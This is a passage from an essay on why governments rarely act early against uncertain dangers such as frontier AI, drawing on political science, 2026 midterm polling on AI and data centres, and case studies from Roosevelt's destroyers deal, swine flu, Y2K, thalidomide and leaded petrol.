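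In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), James Q. Wilson classified policies by who pays for them and who gains. When a few firms bear the cost and everybody shares the benefit, the firms have a strong reason to organise, while each beneficiary gains too little to bother. For example, if a law required independent tests of frontier models, a handful of developers would pay for the tests and perhaps lose weeks on each release, while some 340 million Americans would each become slightly less likely to suffer in a catastrophe that may never happen.

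Laws of this kind do sometimes pass. Wilson thought they usually needed an "entrepreneur", someone who could draw attention to the problem and put the opponents on the defensive, as Ralph Nader did with unsafe cars in the 1960s.

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, have different politics. Their burdens fall on particular towns, where residents know they are affected and can go to a council meeting. Quinnipiac University asked opponents of a local AI data centre to choose their reasons from a list, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Wilson's scheme helps explain why Americans who were uneasy about AI in 2026 organised against data centres much more than against models.

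In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on company takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and found that the managers of large companies usually got the rules they wanted as long as the public paid little attention to the subject. He attributed this largely to their expertise. A politician who will get no credit for mastering a technical subject tends to rely on companies to explain it, and may leave much of the drafting to informal committees that include their representatives. If the public starts paying attention, politicians have a reason to study the subject themselves, and business loses much of its advantage.

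AI developers are well placed to use this kind of influence, because they hold much of the evidence about their own models. But the managers Culpepper studied agreed that they wanted to keep control of their companies, while AI developers disagree about regulation. Anthropic, for one, accepts that the government should be able to block a release under a proper statute. Weak public attention evidently makes safety laws for frontier models harder to pass but not impossible, since California, New York and Illinois passed them before AI had become a major election issue.

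### Why voters rarely reward preparation

Voters may not reward a government even when it finds time for prevention. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra tested this in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), using US county data on federal spending on disaster relief and on preparedness, damage from natural disasters, and votes in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They looked at whether the president's party did better in a county after the government had spent more there.

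Relief spending won votes for the president's party, but preparedness spending did not. Healy and Malhotra also estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in later damage. So voters gave presidents a reason to spend on relief and neglect the preparations that would have made some of it unnecessary.

The $15 figure is a statistical estimate. Counties did not receive the money at random, and those that seek preparedness grants may be better run in other respects. The figure also depends on how long the benefits last. Researchers can attempt this calculation for natural disasters because they happen often enough, but they can't yet do it for an AI catastrophe. The finding about votes is the main one that carries over to AI. Its explanation is that people notice a relief payment but not the flood damage that preparation prevented.

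In the previous section's worked example, an official who adopted the protective measure would, nine times in ten, have spent public money on a danger that did not exist. When the danger was real, voters would see only the loss that the measure failed to prevent, and might well blame the official for it.

Voters can have sensible reasons to behave like this. They can't easily tell a wise precaution from a wasteful one, and if they rewarded every official who claimed to have prevented a disaster, many officials would soon make that claim. Officials therefore have a reason to prefer precautions with benefits people can see now. New hospital computers may be easier to defend at an election than a testing institute, even if the institute would prevent more harm.

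### What a disaster can change

Sometimes a single event pushes a neglected subject to the top of the agenda. Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), called these "focusing events". They are sudden and fairly rare, they do harm or reveal the possibility of worse harm, and the public learns of them at about the same time as officials do. That leaves the responsible companies little time to settle the matter quietly. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills since the 1970s but did not pass the Oil Pollution Act until 1990, the year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska.

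A disaster does not always prompt lawmakers to prevent future harm. Birkland found that Congress talked more about reducing future damage after earthquakes than after hurricanes, when it concentrated on relief. He attributed the difference to seismologists and engineers who had long pressed for safer buildings, while hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates. Kingdon would have said that the earthquake experts had a solution ready when the opportunity came. People who draft AI bills with no prospect of passing them soon may also be preparing solutions for a later opportunity.

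Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed The Argument's poll with Jain, worries that the public won't focus on AI until there is a crisis. If he is right, voters would demand protection against the worst harms only after suffering one of them, too late for the law to prevent it. A near miss would let them learn about the danger with much less harm. The break-in at Hugging Face was closer to a near miss than to a disaster, and most of the polls in the table above were taken before it. It is even harder for gradual harms to get the public's attention, because a slow loss of jobs or of human control over important decisions might never produce a single event that everybody notices.

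### Industry money in the 2026 elections

Some AI companies and investors went beyond quiet influence and funded super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that opposes strict AI rules, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, according to the Wall Street Journal. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was donating $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

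Opponents of regulation in the AI industry seem to have gained little from their spending in the November elections. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn their spending into victories, and Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, write that voters rejected industry-backed candidates. This is what would be predicted by Culpepper's theory, which holds that a company's advantages shrink once voters pay attention.

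However, 2026 was also a bad year for Republicans in general. In the Associated Press's survey of about 80,000 voters, described in Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026), about four in ten said they had voted for Congress partly to express opposition to Trump. Some industry-backed candidates would have lost whatever their views on AI. Election results also don't show the influence of such money when a legislator drops a bill for fear of a well-funded opponent.

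### Acting while few people are watching

Weak public attention makes it hard to pass a statute, but an official who already has the necessary power doesn't need one. The official can write guidance, hire testers or negotiate with companies, and few outsiders will object while only specialists follow the subject. These may be the easiest conditions for making the reversible decisions Collingridge favoured, since an agency can drop a failed measure more readily if it doesn't have to admit the mistake publicly.

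Weak public attention also benefits the companies. An agency that depends on developers for information may end up adopting the rules they suggest. If they refuse to cooperate, the agency has no engaged public to appeal to. Polls are a weak substitute, because general support for regulation is not support for a particular order, and the AI Policy Institute's results shifted by nineteen points depending on how the question was worded.

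Early measures can also stay out of public view only until people lose something they use. The Commerce Department did not publish its June letter, but the matter could not stay between the department and Anthropic once customers lost access to the models.

### Attention during 2026

AI became a more prominent public issue during 2026, largely because of data centres. After the state elections of November 2025, Goldman (2025), in *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win*, called data centres a possible "sleeper issue" for the following year. By late August 2026, Levy (2026), in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*, wrote that disputes over data centres had already changed the midterm elections.

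The Annenberg Public Policy Center measured part of the shift in two survey waves, interviewing mostly the same people in both. Opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61%. The share saying that the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by only about 2.5 points, which could be chance, and the share expecting AI to harm the country did not change significantly either. Americans' opposition to local data centres is therefore a poor guide to how worried they are about AI.

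In November, voters in ten states decided local measures on data centres. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, cites the election website Ballotpedia, which counted 41 such contests, 40 of them won by the side opposing development. Other trackers give somewhat different totals.

The exit polls are harder to interpret. The 56% figure comes from NBC News, and Nazzaro and Frazin break it down into 23% of voters who called the issue "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33% who called it a "major" factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that it was a major factor for over half of voters. This may not be independent confirmation, because the two networks shared a single poll with several other news organisations in 2025 (CBS News, 2025).

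It is also unclear what voters were responding to. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes NBC's figure as covering "AI and data centers", Nazzaro and Frazin mention only data centres, and CBS refers to "AI data centers". If the question named only data centres, the figure might leave out voters who are afraid of losing control of AI.

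Other evidence suggests that opposition to data centres comes more from their effects on the surrounding area than from distrust of AI. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) presents an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed data centres in their communities. When respondents explained the opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% mentioned quality of life, and 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry.

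The economy still mattered more to voters than AI did. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026) reports that in the Associated Press's survey, about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. A month earlier, registered voters rated sixteen issues one by one in Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), and AI came eleventh. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said after the election that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes.

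| What voters had to say about AI | Poll (2026) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A crucial or major factor in their vote, with data centres | NBC News exit poll, November (The Free Press Journal) | 56% |
| Very important to their vote | Pew Research Center, published October | 44% (economy: 84%) |
| New AI laws should be a high priority for Congress | AP-NORC, October (National Herald) | about 40% (cost of living: about 80%) |
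| One of their two top issues | The Argument, May–June (Jain) | 6% |
| What drove their vote | Cygnal, after the election (Mills) | 1% |

These figures are consistent with one another, since the share falls when people have to choose. The polls also differ in date and sample, so the table can't show whether public attention to AI rose or fell between June and November. Cygnal's respondents were also critical of the industry. When asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

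Opposition to data centres also did not determine how people voted. CBS News found that most opponents backed Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed having a new data centre nearby, and they mostly voted Republican anyway. In the August survey, opponents were more likely to support Democratic candidates even after allowing for party and ideology. This correlation does not show whether data centres changed anyone's mind or whether people already moving towards the Democrats adopted the party's position.

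Politicians acted before researchers had settled this question. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew in 2026, he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called it a pause "in name only" and went on to win the election. Strong public attention can evidently make an official act quickly, but not necessarily carefully.

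Attention to AI also differs by party. In Pew's poll, 54% of supporters of Democratic candidates called AI very important to their vote, against 34% of supporters of Republican candidates. Members of the new Congress from either party have good reason to be wary of a data centre back home. They have less reason to spend months on a law about testing frontier models, because none of these polls measured how much weight voters would give to that.

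## When officials moved first against war, epidemic and computer failure

Weak public demand has not always stopped governments from acting. American officials acted early, though in different senses, when Franklin Roosevelt helped Britain in 1940 and 1941, when Gerald Ford tried to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu in 1976, and when Bill Clinton's administration prepared computers for the year 2000. It is easy to pick out the parts of such cases that suit a conclusion, so this section asks the same five questions of each:

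1. What did officials know?
2. What did the public believe at that date?
3. Which legal power did officials use?
4. What did they do?
5. How did it turn out?

### Roosevelt and aid to Britain

In May 1940, as German armies advanced through France, Winston Churchill asked Roosevelt for forty or fifty old American destroyers. Officials in Washington knew Britain needed ships, but they didn't know whether it would hold out. Opponents could argue that Germany might capture the destroyers and use them against the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 1940 Destroyers for Bases Deal and the Expansion of Presidential Power*. Roosevelt was also about to seek an unprecedented third term, and both parties had a strong anti-interventionist wing.

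Most Americans wanted to help Britain but not to fight. In September 1939, the polling firm Gallup had found overwhelming opposition to entering the war. Time's *War & Peace* reported some of Gallup's 1940 results. Others appear in Teaching American History's *Gallup Polls January 1940-January 1941*, its companion *Gallup Polls April-October 1941* and a transcription called *Gallup Polls (1941)*.

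| Date | Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1939 | Declare war on Germany and send forces? | 8% yes, 90% no | Gallup |
| May 1940 | Is aid to Britain more important than avoiding all risk of war? | 36% yes | Time |
| September 1940 | Help England win, even at the risk of war, or keep out? | 52% help, 48% keep out | Teaching American History |
| January 1941 | The same | 60% help, 40% keep out | Teaching American History |
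| January 1941 | Vote to enter the war or stay out? | 12% enter, 88% stay out | Teaching American History |
| April 1941 | Should the navy guard ships carrying war materials to Britain? | 41% yes, 50% no | Teaching American History |
| September 1941 | Should the navy shoot at German submarines or warships on sight? | 62% approve, 28% disapprove | *Gallup Polls (1941)* |

Roosevelt was close to public opinion on aid, though he can look far ahead of it if only the poll question about entering the war is cited. *Historians and the isolationists* concludes from the polls that Americans broadly favoured his policy, even at the risk of war. He had more reason to worry about Congress, which in June 1940 had barred transferring any naval vessel unless the chief of naval operations certified that it was not essential to national defence.

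On 2 September 1940, Britain and the United States exchanged diplomatic notes instead of signing a treaty. Britain got fifty destroyers, and the United States got 99-year leases on sites for bases from Newfoundland to British Guiana. Roosevelt sent the documents to Congress for its information but did not ask for a vote. His attorney general, Robert Jackson, had advised him a week earlier that he didn't need one (American Presidency Project, 1940).

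Jackson first argued that the exchange did not have to be a treaty, which would have required approval by two-thirds of the Senate. The United States would receive rights to the bases without promising to build or defend anything, so there was no future obligation for the Senate to ratify.

An 1883 statute let the president decide how to dispose of naval vessels, but the June act required the chief of naval operations to certify that a ship was not essential to defence. Jackson advised that the chief could take the value of the bases into account, so a destroyer still in service might count as inessential if the exchange as a whole strengthened American defences. He pointed out that senators had deliberately removed wording that would have limited transfers to equipment that "cannot be used".

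The last obstacle was a 1917 law that, when the United States was neutral, banned sending a warship out of the country with the intent of delivering it to a nation at war. Jackson read the law as covering only ships built or armed for that purpose, which the old destroyers were not. This is the weakest part of the opinion, because the wording applies at least as naturally to a ship whose delivery was first intended when it departed. Critics called his reading of the statutes "tortured", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*.

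Jackson did not approve everything Roosevelt wanted. In the same opinion, he said that small "mosquito boats" could not go to Britain, because the navy was still building them and would be finishing them for a country at war. But the certificate was a weaker check than it appeared, because the navy came under pressure to provide it, according to Oxford University Press' *Jackson Opinion on Exchange of Naval Bases for Destroyers*.

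Jackson's argument worked for old ships, but Britain also needed new weapons and was running out of dollars to buy them. Only Congress could provide the money. Roosevelt won re-election in November 1940 and then sought a statute. The Lend-Lease Act, which Congress passed in March 1941 after two months of debate, let him supply any country whose defence he considered vital to that of the United States. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *Destroyers For Bases Agreement, September 2, 1940* describes the exchange as setting the stage for this law.

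Roosevelt was less open about the USS *Greer*, an American destroyer. On 4 September 1941, a British aircraft warned the *Greer* of a German submarine ahead. The *Greer* followed the submarine for hours and reported its position to the aircraft, which dropped depth charges. The submarine then fired a torpedo at the *Greer* and missed. In a radio address a week later, Roosevelt said the submarine had fired first and without warning, but left out the pursuit and the British attack. He announced that American ships would no longer wait for German submarines to strike first.

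Gallup conducted the September poll in the table after this speech but before the navy gave a Senate committee a fuller account in October. The 62% who approved of shooting on sight had therefore heard a misleading justification for it, and nobody can know how many would have approved if they had known the facts. Senator J. William Fulbright later argued that Roosevelt's deceit in a good cause had made it easier for Lyndon Johnson to deceive the country over Vietnam.

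The United States entered the war in December 1941, after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The danger had proved real and the Allies won, so people have judged Roosevelt's methods less harshly than they would have after a false alarm. Jackson's opinion has become a precedent for broad presidential power over foreign policy and military property, though the Allied victory did not make its reading of the 1917 law any more convincing.

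### The swine flu programme of 1976

Ford had a firmer legal basis than Roosevelt but much less evidence of danger. In February 1976, the Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in four soldiers at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey. One of them had died. Scientists believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. Tests suggested that up to 500 recruits there had caught the new virus, but investigators found no human outbreak anywhere else.

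*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), the official study of the programme, describes how the reported danger grew as officials passed the news upwards. The CDC's expert advisers met on 10 March. Most privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they didn't discuss these figures with one another. The chance of a pandemic as deadly as the one in 1918 was lower still.

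On 10 March, most of the experts thought a pandemic unlikely. David Sencer, the CDC's director, then wrote a memorandum that described widespread swine flu as a "strong possibility" and mentioned the deaths in 1918. On 15 March, David Mathews, the cabinet secretary responsible for health, told the White House budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year.

The public had heard little about swine flu by then. The voters Healy and Malhotra studied gave presidents no credit for preparedness, but the officials of 1976 were thinking about blame. Mathews believed that nobody could face voters after a pandemic and explain that the odds had seemed too low to act. Ford's advisers warned him that the programme could not help him politically, since people would complain of sore arms if there was no pandemic and of too little vaccine if there was one.

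On 24 March, Ford announced that he would ask Congress for $135 million to produce enough vaccine for every American. Congress approved the money within three weeks. Ford acted before there was proof of an epidemic or public demand for a vaccine, but he used money Congress had approved for the purpose, and vaccination was voluntary.

Insurers then refused to cover the manufacturers, who would not bottle the vaccine without insurance. Congress hesitated over a bill to make the federal government the defendant in any lawsuit. In early August, a mysterious lung disease, now called Legionnaires' disease, broke out among people who had attended a convention in Pennsylvania. The CDC ruled out swine flu on 5 August, but the scare had already built support for the bill. The House approved it before members had copies to read, and Ford signed it on 12 August. By the end of August, 93% of Americans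 had heard of the programme and 53% intended to get vaccinated, according to Gallup.

Vaccination began on 1 October, and more than 40 million civilians received the vaccine in eleven weeks, twice as many as in any previous flu season. *Vaccine Hesitancy* gives a total of over 45 million, perhaps because Neustadt and Fineberg's lower figure leaves out military and veterans' programmes.

In November, a doctor in Minnesota reported a vaccinated patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is sometimes fatal, and more cases followed. Early data suggested that the syndrome was about seven times as common among vaccinated people, according to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*. Neustadt and Fineberg give a later estimate of eleven times, but the risk was still about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of death about 1 in 2 million. At those rates, 40 million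 vaccinations would lead to about 380 cases and 20 deaths. Stopping a severe pandemic would have been well worth that risk, but there was no pandemic. The government suspended the programme on 16 December and never resumed mass vaccination.

Neustadt and Fineberg reject the suspicion that Ford was playing party politics. One of their main criticisms is that Sencer combined two decisions with different deadlines. Manufacturers had about two weeks to order the eggs in which they grew the vaccine, but nobody had to decide in March whether to start vaccinating in the autumn. Russell Alexander, a CDC adviser, asked at the March meeting when they would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead. A reporter who was there recalled that nobody answered.

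In July, Ford asked whether anything had changed. Theodore Cooper, the senior health official, replied that a pandemic was still possible and its probability unknown. Most specialists had lowered their estimates after months without a new case, but Cooper's answer could not reflect this because it gave no estimate. Ford decided to continue.

Neustadt and Fineberg therefore want officials to say in advance what evidence would make them change course, when they would do so, and what they would do instead. For example, the government could have made and distributed the vaccine but begun mass vaccination only after a second outbreak of a stated size. This is much like imposing safeguards on an AI model once a test shows a dangerous capability, and both depend heavily on having enough time to respond.

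Sencer thought there would not be enough time. Air travellers could carry flu across the country quickly, and the vaccine took two weeks to work. CDC staff expected a vaccination campaign to take two to three months, while a pandemic strain could spread widely in less than two. One state health commissioner claimed he could have vaccinated his state in six weeks. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading flu specialist who had advised Ford, later defended immediate vaccination in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* as based on the science available.

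If Sencer was right about the timing, waiting for a second outbreak would have led to more deaths in a real pandemic. But his case weakened in June, when trials showed that a single dose worked poorly in children, who had been the main spreaders in earlier pandemics. The programme could no longer do what he had promised in March. The CDC's advisers debated storing the vaccine that month, but state officials said their plans had gone too far to change.

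The programme left the CDC with better disease surveillance but a damaged reputation, and Sencer lost his job. Neustadt and Fineberg thought in 1978 that the effect on the general public was probably small, but *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* describes a lasting loss of confidence.

### The year 2000 computer problem

Officials preparing for the year 2000 knew the cause of the danger and its exact date. To save computer memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so a program might read "00" as 1900 and calculate that someone born in 1960 was minus 60 years old. Engineers could find this fault by setting a computer's clock forward. But nobody could work out how many faults would matter, or how far a failure at one bank or power company would disrupt others.

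The public was fairly worried at first. Gallup polls for the National Science Foundation and *USA Today* found that in December 1998 about a third of Americans expected major problems, and in March 1999 about a fifth did. Officials had to encourage companies to make repairs without alarming people so much that they emptied their bank accounts.

In February 1998, Clinton signed an executive order that created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, led by John Koskinen, a former budget official. The order directed federal agencies to repair their systems but could not compel private companies to do the same. Koskinen's council brought industries together to share information and report on their progress. Bank regulators used their existing powers to inspect banks' preparations.

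Companies were reluctant to discuss their Year 2000 computer faults in case someone used their statements against them in court, much as Casper and colleagues describe AI companies avoiding creating records of danger. In October 1998 Congress responded with the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which limited the use of such statements as evidence. Congress also provided more than $3 billion in emergency funds for federal repairs.

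The federal government spent roughly $8.5 billion on the Y2K problem. The Commerce Department estimated in 1999 that total American spending, public and private, would be about $100 billion. Some of this money bought new computers that their owners would soon have needed anyway, so prevention alone cost less.

On 1 January 2000, banks stayed solvent and power stations kept running. The failures that did occur were far smaller than the general breakdown some people had predicted. The United States lost the ability to process images from some spy satellites for several hours, and a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, went on to miscalculate the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

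The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the Y2K spending had been unnecessary. Countries that started late and spent little, such as Italy, Russia and South Korea, had fared about as well as those that spent heavily. Many small businesses in rich countries had also done little and had few serious problems. He thought many organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke.

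Defenders of the repairs reply that some of these countries depended less on computers. Those that started late could copy others' solutions or install software its makers had already corrected. Small businesses also relied on banks and telephone companies that had spent heavily on repairs. Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer who had led year 2000 work at the consulting firm Deloitte, argued in a 2017 lecture that engineers had found and repaired many serious faults before the date. Although he had an interest in defending the effort, the faults were real.

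Thomas and Quiggin can both be largely right. A fault in a bank's payment system was worth finding in advance, while a fault that printed the wrong date on a receipt could be fixed later. The comparison with Italy is weak evidence about whether banks should have made repairs, but it suggests that many organisations checked more than they needed to.

### Why prevention is hard to credit

A quiet New Year's Day could reveal little about whether the danger had been serious, because people would expect one if the repairs had worked or if there had been little danger. As an invented example, suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the faults would have caused a disaster if left alone, and a 90% chance that the repairs would prevent it. A quiet day is then 90% likely if the danger was serious and certain if it wasn't. After a quiet day, the probability that the danger was serious falls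 only from 50% to about 47%. If the repairs were sure to work, it wouldn't fall at all.

A country that made no repairs provides a better test. If it faced the same danger and had only a 20% chance of escaping by luck, a quiet day there would cut the probability that the danger was serious from 50% to about 17%. But if it used few computers, or its suppliers had already corrected its software, it might have had a 70% chance of escaping anyway, and the probability would fall only to about 41%. The dispute about Italy is largely about how likely it was to escape without repairs even if the danger was serious.

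The same test is more conclusive for swine flu. Britain offered the vaccine only to high-risk groups and most countries did even less, yet none of them had an epidemic. The virus had also gone months without spreading before Americans were vaccinated, so vaccination cannot explain why the pandemic never came. This doesn't prove that the experts' odds were wrong, because something with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen. Ford's decision has to be judged by what his advisers knew in March 1976, and the decision to continue by what they knew in July.

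Comparisons become less useful when a danger would affect every country at once, as some of the feared AI catastrophes would. Officials would then have to rely more on the kind of evidence Thomas used, such as faults found in tests that engineers could show would have caused harm. They can gather this evidence only while carrying out the measure, because nobody can test the original system once it has been repaired or replaced.

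## When regulators moved first on drugs, chemicals and new science

An early measure is easier to judge when one country allows a product that another keeps off the market. In the early 1960s, pharmacies across Europe sold the sedative thalidomide while a reviewer in Washington held it back, and the harm abroad showed roughly what approval would have done to American families. This section applies the previous section's five questions to thalidomide, leaded petrol, the gases that damage the ozone layer, and early genetic engineering.

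### Thalidomide

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sleeping pill in 1957. It seemed so harmless that customers didn't need a prescription, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. On 12 September 1960, its American distributor, the William S. Merrell Company, applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it in the United States. Merrell enclosed glowing reports from Europe, so the FDA considered the application routine and gave it to its newest medical officer, Frances Kelsey, as Warsh (2018) recounts. Canada and 20 other countries had already approved the drug, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*.

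Under a 1938 statute, a company had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, but the FDA had only 60 days to object. If the FDA missed the deadline, the drug could go on sale, and Kelsey recalled this happening at least once, according to Smithsonian Magazine. But if a reviewer told the company before then that its application was incomplete, the company had to send more data and the 60 days started again.

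Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* describes how Barbara Moulton, a former FDA officer, advised Kelsey to call the application incomplete. Kelsey wrote to Merrell on 10 November, a day before the 60-day deadline. Merrell had submitted few clinical reports, and most were doctors' testimonials rather than proper studies. The company sent more material, but Kelsey kept finding it inadequate. In December 1960 a British medical journal published reports of painful nerve damage in patients who took thalidomide, which gave her another reason to ask for data. By May 1961 she was also asking for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy.

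Nobody at the FDA knew that thalidomide caused birth defects. Doctors in West Germany and Australia made the connection late in 1961, Grünenthal withdrew the drug, and Merrell gave up its application in March 1962. Few Americans had heard of Kelsey or thalidomide until the *Washington Post* reported the story that July. Kelsey had acted before there was proof of the main danger or any public demand, but she used a power that Congress had given the FDA more than twenty years earlier.

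Thalidomide caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The United States avoided most of this harm by delaying approval, but companies could still give unapproved drugs to doctors for trials with almost no supervision. About 20,000 Americans had taken thalidomide this way by 1962. The FDA identified 17 American children with deformities from the drug, though some of their mothers had got it abroad.

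Warsh cites the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who points out that Kelsey worked in a team, though people often tell this as the story of one stubborn woman. The Cato Institute adds that the FDA had not rejected thalidomide when the news came from Europe, and might well have approved it. It quotes the drug researchers William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who think the drug would have passed even under the stricter law of 1962, because laboratories seldom used the strain of rodent that would have revealed the danger.

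The critics are probably right that Kelsey would not have discovered the birth defects from Merrell's data, but she didn't need to, because terrible harm to children in other countries was already revealing them. The option value argument is at its strongest here because the United States gave up little by waiting for a sleeping pill and learned something decisive in the meantime. The argument would have been weaker if every country had waited, since the evidence came from countries that had not.

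Senator Estes Kefauver had already spent years on a drug bill, at first mainly out of concern about prices. The tragedy drew public attention to his bill, according to the FDA, and Congress passed the amendments unanimously. Hamburg writes in *Celebrating a Public Health Milestone* that President Kennedy signed them on 10 October 1962. Companies now had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to report adverse reactions. They also had to wait for the FDA's approval, so a drug could no longer reach the market just because a deadline had passed.

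The law was passed because of the harm thalidomide caused, but its best-known requirement, proof that a drug is effective, would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the law had cut the number of new drugs reaching Americans by more than half without much improving their quality. Other researchers attribute part of the decline to other causes, since the number of new drugs also fell abroad.

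### Lead in petrol

Merrell had to show that its drug was safe, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to make the case against leaded petrol, which drivers had used for fifty years. Refiners began adding lead in 1923 to stop engines from knocking. By the early 1970s, American cars were emitting about 200,000 tons of lead a year, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009) by Bridbord and Hanson, who had drafted the EPA's rule.

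Officials knew that lead was poisonous in high doses, that people could absorb it from the air, and that about 90% of the lead in the air came from cars. They could not show that lead from petrol alone had made anyone ill, because people also took in lead from food and some children ate flakes of old paint. The lead industry had paid for most of the research and argued that the amount people got from the air was negligible.

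Public concern about pollution had helped bring about the Clean Air Act of 1970, which let the EPA control or ban any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Congress had lead in mind. Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline* records that, in the House debate, one of the bill's sponsors assured a colleague that the government would for the first time be able to order lead out of petrol. But by the time the EPA was ready to act, in late 1973, an Arab oil embargo had left drivers queuing for petrol, and the industry warned that refiners would need more crude oil to replace the lead. Senior officials told Bridbord and Hanson that the rule was politically impossible.

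The EPA first proposed limits in February 1972, to keep lead in the air below two micrograms per cubic metre. Critics pointed out that the studies linking lead in the air to lead in the blood had not separated airborne lead from other sources. The agency dropped that target and argued instead that petrol accounted for a large part of people's total exposure to lead, and the easiest part to reduce. It now stressed the danger to young children, who swallow contaminated dust.

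Other parts of the government still objected. Elliot Richardson, the secretary of health, wrote that there was "no firm evidence" that lead from petrol harmed the general public. Bridbord and Hanson, both in their first jobs after their studies, defended the rule against far more senior officials. They believe colleagues left them alone largely because nobody expected them to succeed.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, went to court over the delay, and in October 1973 the court gave the EPA 30 days to decide. The agency issued its rule on 28 November and published it on 6 December. Refiners had to cut the average lead content of their petrol in stages, to 0.5 grams per gallon after five years. A separate EPA rule required petrol stations to sell lead-free petrol for new cars, because lead ruins catalytic converters.

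### Ethyl Corporation v. EPA

Ethyl Corporation, a maker of lead additives, challenged the rule along with other manufacturers and refiners. They argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm, and that this harm had to come from petrol alone. A panel of three judges struck down the rule by two votes to one. The full federal appeals court in Washington then reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four in March 1976. Judge J. Skelly Wright's majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) ran roughly as follows:

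1. To endanger someone is to threaten harm, so a danger can exist even if no harm follows. A hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it.
2. Elsewhere in the same Act, Congress allowed regulation only of pollutants with an "adverse effect". It had therefore asked for actual harm where it wanted it, and chose different words for fuel additives.
3. Danger depends on both probability and severity. A small chance of a grave harm can be a danger, and so can a larger chance of a lesser one.
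4. The EPA must therefore judge risks, which involves policy as well as fact. It may rely on trends, incomplete data and suspected causes, provided that its conclusion is rational.

Wright added that the agency could not act on "hunches or wild guesses". He also rejected the idea that it could regulate petrol only if petrol was dangerous by itself. If someone's diet adds 30 micrograms of lead to each 100 grams of blood, which is tolerable, and the air adds another 30, the total of 60 may poison them, although neither source would alone. Under Ethyl's reading, the EPA could never have regulated petrol, however ill people became.

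Judge Malcolm Wilkey wrote the strongest dissent, for himself and two colleagues. He objected to the EPA's evidence and procedure, but he did not reject precaution and thought the dispute over the legal standard was largely semantic. Every other department the EPA had asked for comments had criticised its case. The agency then relied on new studies in a report it issued on the same day as the rule, too late for anyone to comment. For example, researchers in Newark had found no significant link between traffic and children's blood lead in May 1973, but reported one in November after adding more children to the sample.

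Wright answered that the Newark study and others like it had played no part in the decision to regulate. Wilkey pointed out that the EPA had described much the same evidence in explaining its reasons. Wilkey seems to have had the stronger argument, and his point about procedure matters more under a precautionary statute than an ordinary one, because if judges won't demand proof, outside experts need a real chance to find the mistakes. Judge George MacKinnon, who also dissented, would have sent the rule back to the EPA for more comment, and blamed the haste on the court's own 30-day deadline.

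Two judges in the majority disagreed over how closely courts should examine the science. Chief Judge David Bazelon thought it dangerous for "technically illiterate judges" to weigh scientific evidence and wanted courts to require a careful, open process instead. Judge Harold Leventhal replied that Congress could give agencies broad powers only because courts checked how they used them, so judges had to learn enough science to do that. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, but four years later it ruled against another agency in its benzene decision.

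### What happened to children's blood lead

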